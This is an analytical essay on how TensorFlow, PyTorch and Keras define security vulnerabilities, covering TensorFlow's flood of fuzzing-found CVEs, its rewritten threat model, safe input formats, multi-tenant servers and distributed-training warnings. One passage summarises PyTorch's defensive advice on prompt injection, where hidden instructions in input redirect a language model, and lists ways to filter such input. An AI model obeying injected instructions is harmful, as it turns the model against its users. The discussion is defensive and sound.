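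The maintainers corrected the fault in a single change to the code. They included it in version 2.11 and promised to copy it into 2.10.1, 2.9.3 and 2.8.4, because those release lines were also affected and still had support. One check on the shape of an argument thus went into four releases. The flaw became CVE-2022-41901 on 18 November 2022, and stack.watch lists at least 17 other TensorFlow CVEs with that date. (The index gives every version up to and including 2.11.0 as affected, which conflicts with the CVE record's account of the fix.)

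The `SparseMatrixNNZ` flaw has a severity score of 7.5 (High). For a flaw that only stops a process, the CVSS formula gives this score when an attacker can exploit it over a network without an account, special conditions or any action by the user. The score therefore applies only if a stranger can send an argument of the wrong rank directly to the operation.

It's hard to think of a service that would let an attacker choose the rank of an op's arguments. Someone who uploads a photograph or types a sentence doesn't control it. An attacker would have to supply the model, in which case they would hardly need the bug, or use a service that passes arguments directly to ops.

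A similar record from March 2023, CVE-2023-25661, is more explicit about the access an attacker needs. It covers a CHECK failure in `Convolution3DTranspose`, a common neural network layer, and specifies that an attacker "must have privilege to provide input" to the call. Its score is lower, at 6.5, even though an outsider's data seems more likely to reach such a layer than to reach `SparseMatrixNNZ`.

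### What TensorFlow's developers said about the work

Mihai Maruseac, a TensorFlow developer, gave a talk in 2022 titled *Enhancing TensorFlow Security*. In his summary, he asks how to stop cyber criminals from attacking systems that use machine learning frameworks, and promises to explain why the field needs security practices. As examples of how the developers secure TensorFlow, he names fuzzing and code transformations (which apply the same edit throughout a large body of code).

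This fits the index, where the developers' own discoveries rose from 10 in 2021 to 39 in 2022. Thirty of the 39 are numbered consecutively, from TFSA-2022-030 to TFSA-2022-059. Many are in the code that reads or optimises a graph before it runs, which a fuzzer that only calls ops would be unlikely to reach. Google had also enrolled TensorFlow in OSS-Fuzz, its continuous fuzzing service for open-source projects, although Kang and colleagues found only six security bugs that the service had reported there.

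Outsiders thought well of the TensorFlow team. Christou and colleagues took its prompt response, and its willingness to assign CVEs to bugs that only caused crashes, as a sign that such flaws matter. But the last version of the old policy no longer included the promised reply times, which suggests that the maintainers were finding it hard to keep up.

### Real memory errors and doubtful attackers

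The best evidence in favour of the surge comes from the Brown researchers' triage. They examined IvySyn's 26 TensorFlow segmentation faults with AddressSanitizer, a tool that reports how a program misused memory. Eighteen were null pointer faults, which an attacker can use only to crash the program. The other eight let whoever chose the arguments read memory elsewhere (six faults) or write to it (two), and an attacker might build on such faults to take control of the process. Christou and colleagues reported that the `EditDistance` flaw, which they describe as a memory corruption, received a critical rating.

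Christou and colleagues also responded to the objection that outsiders cannot reach these ops. They pointed to IBM's Watson Discovery, which uses TensorFlow internally. IBM's security bulletin said an attacker could exploit TensorFlow flaws by sending "a specially-crafted request". IBM therefore believed that an outsider's request might reach a faulty op, but Christou and colleagues did not test this, and they say that IvySyn does not study how an attacker could exploit a flaw within a particular application.

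Some of the other advisories plainly concern data or tools that strangers can influence. TFSA-2022-047 is a memory error in the op that decodes PNG images. TFSA-2021-167 and TFSA-2022-060 both cover code injection in `saved_model_cli`, a command-line tool for examining saved models, whose users may not expect to run anything. A fault in TensorFlow Lite's `CONV_3D_TRANSPOSE`, which an Arm employee reported in 2022, could produce wrong results as well as overflow a buffer, so it mattered even to people whose models were not malicious.

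Other evidence suggests that only a small proportion of the flaws were serious. Fewer than one in ten of the TensorFlow crashes that IvySyn reproduced gave any access to memory, and the other 78 could only stop the process. Arch Linux, a volunteer-run version of Linux, publishes its own severity ratings for flaws in the software it distributes. It rated 96 of the 108 CVEs in TensorFlow's first batch of 2021 as low, 5 as medium, 4 as high and 3 as critical. The 96 include 16 that Arch lists under "arbitrary code execution". Arch gives no reasons, but a low rating for such a flaw makes sense if the attacker would already need to control the model.

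A few records describe no clear victim. CVE-2022-41911 concerns a type conversion that TensorFlow performs when it prints a tensor. C++ doesn't define the result for some values, "so sanitizers/fuzzers will crash". The description mentions no other harm, but the score is 7.5, the same as for `SparseMatrixNNZ`.

Feng and colleagues argued that small bugs matter because developers at small companies often download a model from a site that works like an app store and adapt it to their needs. A malicious author could plant a model there that attacks its user when it receives normal inputs. The danger is real, but it doesn't depend on bugs, as TensorFlow's policy already stated. Feng and colleagues' slide labels the malicious-model threat "Open Question".

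The number of CVE advisories also made TensorFlow look much less safe than PyTorch, a difference that IvySyn's results do not support. IvySyn's crashes in PyTorch included 33 segmentation faults, of which the Brown team could analyse 29. Nineteen of those were more than null-pointer dereferences, compared with eight in TensorFlow, and the rate per kernel was slightly higher in PyTorch. Kang and colleagues could not compare CVE records for PyTorch as they did for TensorFlow because, they wrote, PyTorch's developers did not assign CVEs to potential security weaknesses.

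## TensorFlow's rewritten policy and its narrower definition of a vulnerability

TensorFlow's maintainers had replaced the old security policy by 20 May 2024, the date of a copy of the new one on the code-analysis site Code Climate. The new policy keeps the title *Using TensorFlow Securely* and the premise that models are programs, but drops the general rule that any unclean exit or stray memory access is a vulnerability. Whether a fault counts as a vulnerability now also depends on who could cause it, and whether that person could do so in a use of TensorFlow that the maintainers consider safe.

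### When the text changed, and why

The document has no date or named authors, but the advisories suggest a rough earliest date. TensorFlow's index has 20 entries for 2023, most of them similar to those of the previous two years. Fifteen credit Qihoo 360's AIVul team, and one concerns a segmentation fault in `tf.raw_ops.Print`, an op that prints a tensor. GitLab's *Advisories for Pypi/Tensorflow package* shows that several of these flaws were fixed in versions 2.12.0 and 2.11.1, released in March 2023. The maintainers were apparently still using the old definition then, which would put the rewrite between March 2023 and May 2024. But they may have changed the text earlier and published the batch because they had already accepted the reports.

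At about the same time, crash reports were also losing value on huntr, a website that pays researchers for finding flaws in open-source software. It lists 18 reports on TensorFlow, only one of which earned a bounty ($75) and a CVE number. That report, from February 2022, concerned an insecure temporary file. Two crash reports dated 31 March 2023 are marked "not applicable". An April 2024 report of a crash in `tf.nn.max_pool3d` when one argument is too large is marked "informative". TensorFlow had published an advisory in 2021 for a crash in the same function when its size argument was zero or negative. These labels may reflect huntr's own rules, so they cannot be used to date the change in TensorFlow's policy.

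The maintainers do not explain in the document why they rewrote it, nor do they mention the hundreds of advisories from 2021 and 2022. In the last version of the old policy, they said the number of reports limited their speed, so workload is a plausible motive, but there is no stronger evidence for it. They do give reasons for some of the individual rules. A copy of the policy from June 2026 has the same rules, word for word.

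### Two conditions for a vulnerability

The new text contains two general conditions. Under one, memory corruption in an op can count as a security issue only if it is "reachable and exploitable through production-grade, benign models". "Reachable" means that the model uses the faulty op and a bad value can get to it, and "exploitable" means that an attacker could take advantage of the error. The maintainers don't define "production-grade", but it presumably excludes a small model written only to reach the flaw. A benign model is one written without hostile intent.

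The other condition applies to all flaws. The maintainers recognise them as vulnerabilities "only when they occur in scenarios that we outline as safe". Their examples of discouraged uses are running untrusted models or checkpoints and parsing data in formats outside a list of safe ones.

The document describes only two uses as safe: processing untrusted input in eight named formats and compiling models through the recommended tools. It either warns about every other use or does not mention it.

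Both conditions contain the word "only", so read strictly, a flaw must meet both. Suppose a company's program sorts customers' messages by topic, and a message of an unusual length makes an op write past the end of its buffer. The model is benign and in production, and a customer can reach the flaw. But plain text is not one of the eight formats, although the maintainers mention text among the things TensorFlow can process, so the second condition, taken literally, would exclude the flaw. It's hard to believe the maintainers intend this. They would probably accept the report, but they would be using their judgement rather than following the rule as written.

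The conditions also require researchers to show more. Under the old policy, Christou and colleagues needed only to show that a badly shaped handle made `DeleteSessionTensor` crash the process, but now they would also have to explain how someone other than the model's author could choose the handle.

### Why a hostile model's crash adds nothing

The argument behind the benign-model condition has four steps:

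1. To trigger a typical bug in an op, an attacker has to choose the op's arguments.
2. Whoever chooses the arguments has written or altered the model.
3. Whoever writes or alters the model can already read files, write files and, in effect, run any code, using ops that work as intended.
4. The bug therefore gives the attacker nothing new.

The argument works well for many of the published flaws, such as CVE-2022-23582. According to AVID, a public database of flaws in AI systems, a malicious user could alter a saved model so that the function `TensorByteSize` would hit a CHECK failure. Someone who can alter the file could just as easily add an op that overwrites the victim's documents.

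It can also apply to flaws with more serious descriptions. GitLab's *TensorFlow has segfault in array_ops.upper_bound* includes a flaw in two pooling ops, which shrink an array by summarising neighbouring values. An illegal `pooling_ratio` lets an attacker access heap memory, "leading to a crash or remote code execution". But a network's author normally sets the pooling ratio when building the model, and a person who uploads a picture has no influence over it.

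The second step fails when a service lets outsiders choose arguments or shapes but not the graph. CIRCL's *CVE-2021-29534 (GCVE-0-2021-29534)*, a record kept by Luxembourg's computer incident response centre, describes a CHECK failure in `SparseConcat`, an op that joins sparse tensors. An unsuitable value in a tensor's declared shape could end the process. For example, a shop's recommendation service might receive each customer's purchase history as a sparse tensor. If the server doesn't check the declared shape before passing it on, a customer can crash the model for everyone. The customer can't add ops to the graph, so the crash is a real gain for an attacker.

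The shop could check the shape first, and arguably should, but its developers would need to know that TensorFlow ends the whole process over a bad shape instead of returning an error. An advisory would have included that information.

A flaw from 2020 shows that outsiders might also influence arguments that a model calculates. It affected TensorFlow Lite code that adds up groups of numbers. Each number has a segment id that identifies its group. The code assumed that the ids were in increasing order, so it used the last one to set the size of the output. If the ids were 0, 5 and 1, for example, it would make room for groups 0 and 1 and then try to write a result for group 5.

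The maintainers' suggested workaround, reproduced on stack.watch, was for users to add a check to the code that loads the model. This would help only if the ids were stored in the model. If the model generated them while running, users would need a separate check at that point. The maintainers therefore knew that the ids might depend on data. A model that calculated them from a visitor's upload could let the visitor write outside the array without controlling the graph.

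CIRCL's *CVE-2021-37679 (GCVE-0-2021-37679)* (2021) describes a flaw that can occur without unusual arguments. The function `tf.map_fn` applies a calculation to each row of a tensor. If a programmer nested one call inside another, passed in a ragged tensor, whose rows have different lengths, and did not declare the output type, TensorFlow filled part of the output with leftover contents of the heap. In the published example, two outputs should have been identical, but the last row of one contained stray memory. A service that returned such an output to its users might have leaked other people's data. But a developer would probably notice the wrong numbers in testing, so the flaw probably affected few production models.

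The benign-model condition is better than the bare argument here, because it keeps cases like the segment ids in scope. If a legitimate model passes a visitor's data to the faulty op, the memory error counts as a vulnerability. The condition doesn't clearly help the shop, because a CHECK failure is not memory corruption.

The third step fails for services that restrict strangers' models to a vetted list of ops, because a memory bug there gives a hostile author new powers. The new policy does not mention this arrangement. Since it is not among the safe scenarios, a flaw that breaks it is presumably out of scope, and operators who relied on a list of safe ops have lost the protection the old definition gave them. The argument holds again if the model runs in a sandbox, because a hostile model there can reach the same things with or without the bug.

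### Eight safe input formats

TensorFlow's maintainers consider it safe to process untrusted data in eight formats: PNG, BMP, GIF, WAV, RAW, RAW_PADDED, CSV and PROTO. The first three are image formats, and WAV is an audio format. RAW and RAW_PADDED are plain bytes that TensorFlow converts directly into numbers, CSV is a simple text format for tables, and PROTO stands for protocol buffers, Google's format for structured messages. Users should sandbox the processing of any other format, including those supported by the companion package tensorflow-io.

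TensorFlow also stores its graphs as protocol buffers, but the safe list covers only messages that a program treats as data. Loading an untrusted graph is still equivalent to running untrusted code, whatever the graph's format.

The maintainers say that they based the list on the "security history" of the libraries that handle each format. That history includes the early flaws in the GIF and BMP decoders, and TensorFlow's index also lists another GIF flaw from 2023 and two PNG flaws from a single batch in 2022. "Security history" might mean that researchers have examined these decoders closely and the maintainers have fixed the flaws those researchers found. That would be a reasonable basis for trust, but the maintainers don't describe their criteria or say what would cause them to remove a format.

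JPEG, the most common format for photographs, is not on the list, so a website that classifies visitors' photographs falls outside the safe scenarios unless it refuses JPEG files or decodes them in a sandbox. The old policy mentioned libjpeg-turbo, a library for reading JPEG files, as one of the third-party components that might contain vulnerabilities. Converting the pictures to PNG would not remove the danger by itself, because something has to decode the JPEG first.

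The list also leaves unclear whether its assurances extend to ops that run after decoding. One advisory from 2023 concerns a floating point exception in `AudioSpectrogram`, an op that converts a sound wave into a table of frequencies. An ordinary model could pass sound from a WAV file to this op. The maintainers describe working with untrusted WAV input as safe, which ought to cover the later steps as well as the decoder. But they trust the format because of the libraries that read and convert it, and these don't necessarily include every op that handles the sound afterwards.

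### Compilers and eager mode

TensorFlow can pass a graph to XLA, a compiler that turns it into faster machine code. The maintainers state that compiling models through the entry points documented for XLA and JAX (another Google numerical framework that uses XLA) "should be safe". They advise caution with some of the compiler's testing and debugging tools, because these are not meant for untrusted data.

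The warning about the tools refers specifically to untrusted models, so the assurance about the recommended entry points seems to cover untrusted models too. If so, those entry points are the one place where a hostile model could still reveal a vulnerability in TensorFlow. The exception makes sense because compiling a model only translates it, so a user who compiles a stranger's model without running it has not yet agreed to run the stranger's code.

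The boundary is hard to apply because programs often compile a model when they first run it. Six of the 20 advisories from 2023 mention XLA in their titles, such as "Segfault in Bincount with XLA", but the titles don't show whether the crash was in the XLA compiler or in the machine code it produced. A crash in the compiler might still be in scope, while a crash in the compiled code would be in scope only if the model were benign.

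The rules on eager mode address a weakness that helped the fuzzers. In graph mode, TensorFlow runs shape inference functions, which work out the shape of an op's output from the shapes of its inputs. Some of these functions also reject bad arguments. Eager mode skips shape inference functions, so a bad argument can reach the kernel with fewer checks.

The maintainers regard the security impact as low because an attacker would have to control the model to exploit it. They also advise against using eager mode to serve models to users, partly because it is slower. Their reasoning has the same gap as the general argument, since a user's data can sometimes determine a shape. Graph mode would not always prevent this, because TensorFlow often builds a graph before the input's size is known, and shape inference can't reject an unknown size.

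### Servers that several customers share

When a TensorFlow server runs models for many customers, or tenants, the maintainers make its operator responsible for keeping the tenants apart. Any tenant who provides a model, graph or checkpoint can execute code inside the service, so the operator has to stop that code from reaching other tenants' data. The operator also has to separate the models' networks, or one tenant might send graphs to run under another's identity. The maintainers do not treat flaws that result from missing isolation as vulnerabilities in TensorFlow.

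They take the same view of denial of service. They acknowledge that one model could bring down the whole server, but argue that models can exhaust its resources in many ways and that operators can use rate limits, access controls and monitors that restart a broken server. This is a sensible answer to a tenant whose model uses up all the memory, but it is less convincing for a CHECK failure, because a single request can crash the server despite a rate limit, and the attacker can repeat the request after each restart.

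The maintainers refer to a denial of service "caused by one model". They don't discuss a request that crashes an otherwise sound model, such as the shop's. The old policy covered this case by treating every unclean exit as a vulnerability.

The maintainers have also dropped the assurance that owners could safely expose a `ModelServer` with audited graphs to an untrusted network. They now mention `ModelServer` only as an example of a program that runs several models at once.

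At least one such crash has since been recorded as a vulnerability. stack.watch's *Tensorflow Google Tensorflow Open source machine learning / AI library* lists CVE-2025-0649, published in May 2025, which affects TensorFlow Serving up to version 2.18.0. When the server processed JSON, a common text format for web requests, a function could call itself without limit until the server crashed. An attacker doesn't need to supply a model to exploit the flaw. The new policy covers every repository in the TensorFlow organisation, and JSON is not among the eight safe formats, so a strict reading would exclude the flaw. It still received a CVE number and a score of 7.5 (High).

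The maintainers add two warnings for servers whose tenants share models. They see no good way to detect a malicious model, so they recommend a sandbox. They also note research showing that data may leak between programs that use the same graphics processor, and they direct reports of such flaws to the hardware's manufacturer.

### Reporting a flaw and getting a fix

Vulnerability reports now go through Google's Bug Hunters form instead of email. At least three advisories from 2022 and 2023 credit Google's reward programme for open-source software, so some researchers were already sending their findings to Google before the new policy text appeared.

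Under the new policy, the maintainers still ask for an attack scenario, which must now show how the flaw violates the threat model. If a researcher finds memory corruption that a TensorFlow model can trigger, they now also ask for a working exploit against one of the models that Alphabet, Google's parent company, has published on TensorFlow Hub.

This takes much more work than fuzzing an op. The researcher has to find an Alphabet model that uses the op, work out how the model's input reaches the faulty argument, and create an input that puts the right value there. The 86 Python programs that Christou and colleagues' tool wrote to reproduce its TensorFlow crashes would not meet the request, because they call ops directly. One advantage of using an Alphabet model is that nobody could claim the researcher had invented an unrealistic one.

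The request is also narrower than the condition, because a flaw counts if any production-grade, benign model can reach it, but the demonstration is supposed to use one of Alphabet's models. If nested calls to `tf.map_fn` on ragged tensors occurred in a hospital's model but in none of Alphabet's, a researcher who found a flaw in them could meet the condition without being able to supply the evidence. The maintainers phrase this as a request ("please demonstrate"), so they may accept other evidence, but they do not say what.

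Google's rules for the reward programme partly match TensorFlow's policy. To earn a reward, a flaw in a product must substantially affect the confidentiality or integrity of users' data. The rule doesn't include availability, so a researcher who can only crash a process should not expect payment. Memory corruption in code that parses files qualifies, and this might include the decoders for the safe formats. Google generally doesn't pay when other people's code causes the problem by passing unchecked input to a function whose documentation requires checked input. The reward for a product flaw is between $101 and about $3,134 for most projects, and can reach $7,500 for the most sensitive ones.

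Some of the rules help researchers. Google's panel judges each flaw by the most dangerous attack it can think of, even if the reporter did not consider it. Google also accepts flaws in third-party libraries. All the flaws in the 2017 study by Xiao and colleagues were in such libraries. The researcher must show that the flaw affects Google's software, and must wait until 30 days after the library's developers have fixed it. Google usually pays only once for each underlying cause, so researchers have little reason to report the same mistake separately for each op, as someone apparently did with the 15 divisions by zero in TensorFlow Lite in 2021.

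The maintainers now promise less about fixes. They will "in general" hold vulnerability fixes for a quarterly release. The new policy omits the old exception for high-impact flaws, although "in general" leaves room for one. It also omits the promises to patch releases up to a year old, warn projects that depend on TensorFlow, and publish an advisory.

The team may have started patching fewer older releases before it changed the policy. The fixes of November 2022 went into version 2.11 and three older release lines. The descriptions from the 2023 batch mention only 2.12.0 and 2.11.1, even though version 2.10 was then about six months old.

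The quarterly release schedule matters more under the narrower definition because the flaws that still qualify are ones that a stranger might exploit against an ordinary model. Under the old rules, many of the flaws awaiting the next release were crashes that only a model's author could cause, so the delay did users little harm.

### Six past advisories under both rules

The table below applies the old and new texts to six published advisories. The maintainers accepted all six as vulnerabilities at the time, and the index still lists them. The verdicts under the new text are hypothetical. "Stated" means the new text directly addresses the case, and "inferred" means the verdict depends on an interpretation of the text and the advisory's title.

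| Advisory | Flaw | Old rule | New rule | Basis for the new verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TFSA-2022-122 | CHECK failure in `EmptyTensorList` | In scope: unclean exit | Out of scope | Inferred: no memory corruption, and the model's author normally chooses the arguments |
| TFSA-2022-170 | CHECK failure in `TensorListScatter` in eager mode | In scope: unclean exit | Out of scope | Inferred: the text rates the impact of eager mode's missing checks as low |
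| TFSA-2023-015 | Segmentation fault in `tfg-translate` | In scope: memory error | Out of scope | Inferred: probably one of the compiler's testing and debugging tools |
| TFSA-2021-193 | Missing validation when loading a checkpoint | In scope: mishandled input | Out of scope | Stated: the text names untrusted checkpoints as a discouraged use |
| TFSA-2022-047 | Use after free in the PNG decoder | In scope: memory error | Probably in scope | Inferred: PNG is a safe format, and ordinary programs decode strangers' pictures |
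| TFSA-2023-004 | Segmentation fault on a GIF with several frames | In scope: memory error | Unclear | Inferred: GIF is a safe format, but the flaw may only cause a crash |

`EmptyTensorList` creates a list that a model can fill with tensors as it runs. A similar flaw in `TensorListResize`, an op from the same family, suggests what an attacker would need. That op caused a CHECK failure when it received a list size that was not a single number. A visitor's data might affect a list's length, but is unlikely to make the size anything other than a single number.

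The flaw in `TensorListScatter` may result from an incomplete fix. The index has an earlier entry, TFSA-2022-129, for a CHECK failure in the same pair of ops, but that entry does not mention eager mode. The first fix may have depended on checks that eager mode skips. The old rule required a second advisory for this flaw, and the new rule would probably require neither advisory.

The verdict on `tfg-translate` depends on what kind of program it is. Other titles in the index link TFG to MLIR, the compiler framework that TensorFlow uses to represent and transform graphs. The name suggests that it translates graphs between formats, which few users would need outside compiler development. If the maintainers considered it a recommended entry point, the verdict would change.

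A use after free occurs when a program keeps using memory it has already released. Attackers can sometimes exploit this type of memory corruption, and here it is in code that reads a picture, so the old and new rules probably agree on TFSA-2022-047. The exploit request could still be awkward for a researcher, because published image models often expect an array of pixels, which the surrounding program decodes from the file. An attack on the model alone might therefore never reach the decoder.

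The GIF flaw meets the format condition just as well, and a visitor to a website could upload the crafted file. It is less clear that the harm qualifies, because a segmentation fault may only be a crash, and the maintainers don't clearly say whether a crash that an outsider causes in a sound program is a vulnerability. If the file could also corrupt memory, the case for accepting the flaw would be as strong as it is for the PNG decoder.

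The maintainers exclude the checkpoint flaw most clearly, but their justification for doing so is the weakest. TensorFlow did not check some of the data it read from a checkpoint file. The maintainers' example of the danger is a model that builds a file path from a stored value. If a user's own graph only multiplies and adds numbers, the supplier of the weights cannot attack that way. A memory error in the code that loads the file could then be the attacker's only means of attack, so the argument that the attacker gains nothing new does not apply. The maintainers exclude the flaw anyway because their list of discouraged uses groups checkpoints with models.

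## How PyTorch came to say that models are programs

PyTorch's developers published a threat model later than TensorFlow's did. The security file that came with version 1.13.1, from December 2022, is seven lines long and doesn't mention models, checkpoints or networks. In the file, titled *Reporting Security Issues*, the developers encourage people to report vulnerabilities, promise to investigate "all legitimate reports", and link to the bug bounty page of Facebook (now Meta) for the disclosure policy, the rewards and "those things that should not be reported".

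PyTorch's scope therefore depended on Meta's general rules for its products. A researcher who had crashed an op by fuzzing could not tell from the file whether the developers would call the crash a vulnerability. Under TensorFlow's policy at that time, any unclean exit counted as a vulnerability. This difference may partly explain why Christou and colleagues crashed ops in both frameworks but apparently got CVE numbers only for the TensorFlow flaws.

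### From seven lines to 87

PyTorch 2.6.0, released in January 2025, came with an 87-line security policy, about 24 times the size of the old one in bytes. The old sentences remain almost word for word near the top, along with the link to Meta's page, but reports now go through a private form on GitHub. Most of the rest is new. A long section headed "Using Pytorch Securely" opens with the claim that models are programs, and a final section describes the project's build system.

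The developers seem to have adopted the long text during 2024. One of its footnotes links to a January 2024 paper on data poisoning, the planting of harmful examples in a model's training data. A developer called malfet cited the policy's restriction on distributed features in *1 High-Security vulnerability found in Black Duck scan*, a thread on PyTorch's developer forum. He was answering a user who described version 2.4.1 as current, which dates the exchange to about September or October 2024.

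PyTorch added the part about its build system last. Two reviewers approved the change, *Document CI/CD security philosophy*, which added 24 lines to a file that already contained the warnings to users. The file was then 87 lines long, the same length as in version 2.6.0, so the developers probably changed little in between. TensorFlow rewrote its policy at roughly the same time, possibly within months.

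### What the developers ask of users

The claim that models are programs is more literally true of PyTorch than of TensorFlow, because a PyTorch model is usually Python code. TensorFlow's maintainers had to explain why a saved graph with no accompanying code could be dangerous, but most people already know that running untrusted Python code is risky.

PyTorch recommends distributing a model's weights and its Python code separately. The developers don't give a reason, but a plausible one is that a user can then read a few hundred lines of Python, or get the code from a source they already trust, and load the weights from a format that can't run code. Users can't do this when a single pickle file mixes the two.

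The developers also tell users to check who wrote the code, preferably through checksums or a record of its origin, and warn, "do not run any pip installed package". Since many people install PyTorch itself with pip, the standard tool for installing Python packages, the developers presumably mean that users shouldn't run just any package they find.

The developers advise users to run "untrusted" models in a sandbox, and they define the term broadly. It includes models by unknown developers and also models that use data from unknown sources, because whoever supplied the data might have poisoned it. Large language models learn from enormous amounts of web text, most of it by people whom nobody has checked. On a strict reading, users should therefore sandbox nearly every large language model, including those from well-known companies. The developers soften this by adding that trustworthiness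 "is not binary" and that users must decide how much caution a model needs.

PyTorch's maintainers are more permissive than TensorFlow's about weights. They prefer safetensors, which they consider the safest but most limited format, and they also consider `torch.load` with `weights_only=True` secure as far as they know. This is useful to someone who has written a model and wants to download only its weights.

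PyTorch's policy doesn't cover everything that hostile weights could do. A safe file format stops code from running while the file loads, but the program may still do something harmful with the values afterwards. TensorFlow's old policy gave the example of a graph in which a stored value decides whether a harmless or an unsafe branch runs. A PyTorch programmer can write the same thing with an ordinary `if` statement, but PyTorch's policy has no equivalent warning.

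The advice on untrusted inputs is mostly about language models. The developers warn of prompt injection, in which an outsider hides instructions in text that a model will read, and suggest testing for it before opening a model to the public. They then list ways to clean the input:

- Validation limits which characters and data types the program accepts.
- Filtering removes scripts or fragments of code.
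- Encoding replaces special characters with safe equivalents.
- Verification uses another tool, which may itself be a model, to look for injected instructions.

Some of this would help someone running a chatbot, but it is little use to someone processing photographs or sound recordings. The passage does not cover the decoders that unpack such files, which TensorFlow's maintainers treat as the main danger. One reason may be that PyTorch leaves image decoding to a companion package, torchvision. The advice to give a model only the permissions it needs and to install security patches promptly is more useful for all kinds of input.

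The developers tell users not to feed sensitive data to an untrusted model "even if runs in a sandboxed environment". A sandbox limits what the model can reach, but the model still receives whatever its user puts in. They also warn that outsiders may be able to recover training data from published weights, especially if the model overfits, meaning it has partly memorised its examples instead of learning general patterns.

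The final part of the policy covers the developers' own responsibilities. Outsiders propose changes to PyTorch's code, and the project tests those changes on its own machines, so a hostile change could attack the machines or later builds. The developers require approval before an outsider's change can start the tests. They also build releases from scratch on cloud machines that they use only once, which is slower but keeps tampered files from earlier builds out of releases. The developers promise to keep this kind of attacker out, and users who install the official package depend on them to do so.

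### "None of the topics"

Near the top of the policy, the developers write that "none of the topics under Using Pytorch Securely are considered vulnerabilities of Pytorch". The advice to users in that section therefore also sets out what the developers don't count as vulnerabilities. Its topics include untrusted models, untrusted inputs, data privacy and distributed features.

Read literally, PyTorch's sentence excludes a lot. In the earlier example, a customer's message makes an op in a benign model write past the end of its buffer. TensorFlow apparently wrote its benign-model condition for this kind of flaw, but PyTorch's sentence would put it out of scope because the attack comes through an untrusted input.

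The developers probably don't mean to exclude nearly everything, because their next sentence invites reports of security vulnerabilities. They also advise users who accept untrusted inputs to install the latest security patches, and there would be little to patch if flaws that an input can trigger didn't count as vulnerabilities. According to OSV, they published an advisory for a way to bypass `weights_only=True`, although that option also falls under the excluded heading.

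A more sensible reading is that a "topic" is a risk described in the text, such as running a hostile model or leaving a training port open to strangers. A faulty op would then not be a topic, and a memory error that a customer's message could trigger would be in scope. But this reading doesn't settle what counts as a vulnerability, because PyTorch's developers say only what doesn't. TensorFlow's maintainers also exclude a lot, but they say more about what does count.

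| Question | TensorFlow's rewritten policy | PyTorch's policy in version 2.6.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Are untrusted weights acceptable? | Discouraged, like untrusted models | Yes, in safetensors or with `weights_only=True` |
| Which input formats are safe? | Eight named formats | None named |
| When does a memory error in an op count? | When production-grade, benign models can reach it | No rule |
| Who deals with a model that crashes a shared server? | The server's operator | Not mentioned |
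| What must a researcher show? | An attack scenario, and for memory corruption an exploit against one of Alphabet's models | Nothing specified in the file |

TensorFlow's rules are harder to satisfy, but a researcher can find out what to prove before starting. PyTorch's rules leave the decision to whoever reads the report. That might suit a researcher whose good argument doesn't fit TensorFlow's categories, for example that a shop customer could crash a recommendation model with a malformed purchase history. PyTorch's developers could accept or reject that report without breaking their own rules.

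The vagueness also affects people outside the project. Corgea, a security company that republishes vulnerability records, lists a crash in the PyTorch op `torch.mkldnn_max_pool2d` as CVE-2025-2953, with a low severity score of 3.3. The record links to the policy's passage on untrusted models. The passage doesn't cover crashes, so readers have to infer that the attacker would probably need to control the model. TensorFlow's maintainers make that argument explicitly in their rules on eager mode.

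### The shared warning about distributed computing

The two policies are most alike where they deal with training on several machines. PyTorch's policy lists three components of the `torch.distributed` package: c10d, which passes data between processes; RPC (remote procedure call), which lets one machine run a function on another; and TCPStore, a small shared store that processes use to find and coordinate with each other.

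The table below gives PyTorch's words beside the substance of TensorFlow's warning about `tf.train.Server`.

| Point | TensorFlow | PyTorch |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | The server is for internal use | "intended for internal communication only" |
| Protection | No authorisation, and unencrypted messages | No "authorization protocol", and messages go "unencrypted" |
| What happens to incoming work | The server runs any graph it receives | The primitives "execute the workload sent without performing any checks" |
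| Consequence | Anyone who can reach the server can run code as its user | "anybody with access to the network can execute arbitrary code" |

The main difference between the two warnings is that PyTorch's developers write "workload" where TensorFlow's maintainers refer to graphs. TensorFlow had its warning years earlier, so PyTorch's text almost certainly derives from it, directly or through another document. The description fits RPC best, because RPC exists to run functions that other machines send.

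PyTorch's developers say they left out these protections for performance. Machines in a training job exchange large amounts of data after every step, so encrypting all of it would slow training. Performance is a weaker reason for leaving out authorisation, because a program could check a password or key once, when another machine connects, and this would take very little time compared with hours of training. A better defence of the design is that operators of large clusters usually protect the whole network. The developers can reasonably rely on that if operators know they are relying on it.

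The scope argument is also stronger here than for ops. Someone who can reach an RPC port can already run code, so a bug in how RPC unpacks messages gives them no new ability. Corgea's *Withdrawn Advisory* records that GitHub withdrew one advisory about such a bug because it describes "known functionality". Tenable's *CVE-2024-48063* marks a similar flaw in the RemoteModule component as disputed because the behaviour is intended, and links to the policy's passage on distributed features.

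The passage also helped at least one user clear a security alert. In the Black Duck thread, the user had updated from version 2.2.2 to 2.4.1 because a scanner flagged a high-risk flaw in RPC, but the alert remained. Malfet pointed out that the flaw's CVE had been rejected and suggested that the policy might be the reason. Another participant added that the software was fine to use as is in a trusted environment. The user attached the discussion and the policy to the alert, and the scanner team removed the flag. Nobody in the thread asked whether the user's network was trusted or whether the project used distributed features.

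### Keras and the template from Google

Keras got its own policy at about the same time. In August 2023 its vulnerability reports still went to TensorFlow, according to a GitHub discussion among Keras (2023) contributors. One of them expected any Keras flaws to have limited impact because the project contains no C++, but the stored-code flaw that later became CVE-2024-3660 did not depend on C++.

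In November 2023, *Add security policy* (Nacht, 2023) gave Keras a short, separate file that asked people to report vulnerabilities privately. Three months later, *Security Awareness for users on Security Policy* (Joyce, 2024) added 61 lines of advice and the familiar statement that none of the topics under "Using Keras Securely" are considered vulnerabilities of Keras.

Several details suggest that the Keras and PyTorch texts have a common source:

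- The sentence excluding the topics is identical in both apart from the project's name.
- The four ways of cleaning input appear in the same order and the same words.
- PyTorch's table of contents links to a heading called "Reporting a Vulnerability". PyTorch's file has no such heading, because the developers kept the old one, "Reporting Security Issues". Keras's file does have it.

The last of these looks like what happens when someone fits a template around an existing file and forgets to correct a link.

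The common source was probably Google's open-source security staff. Pedro Nacht, who wrote the first Keras policy, signed a 2025 post on Google's open-source blog as a member of its GOSST Upstream Team, which works on the security of open-source projects. The post advises developers to define what their project considers a vulnerability in a security policy. Joyce is probably the person who signed *Create a Security Policy file*, a change to another project, as "Joyce" from a Google address. Diogo Teles Sant'Anna, also of Google, co-wrote a revision of Hugging Face's policy for Transformers, a widely used library of language models.

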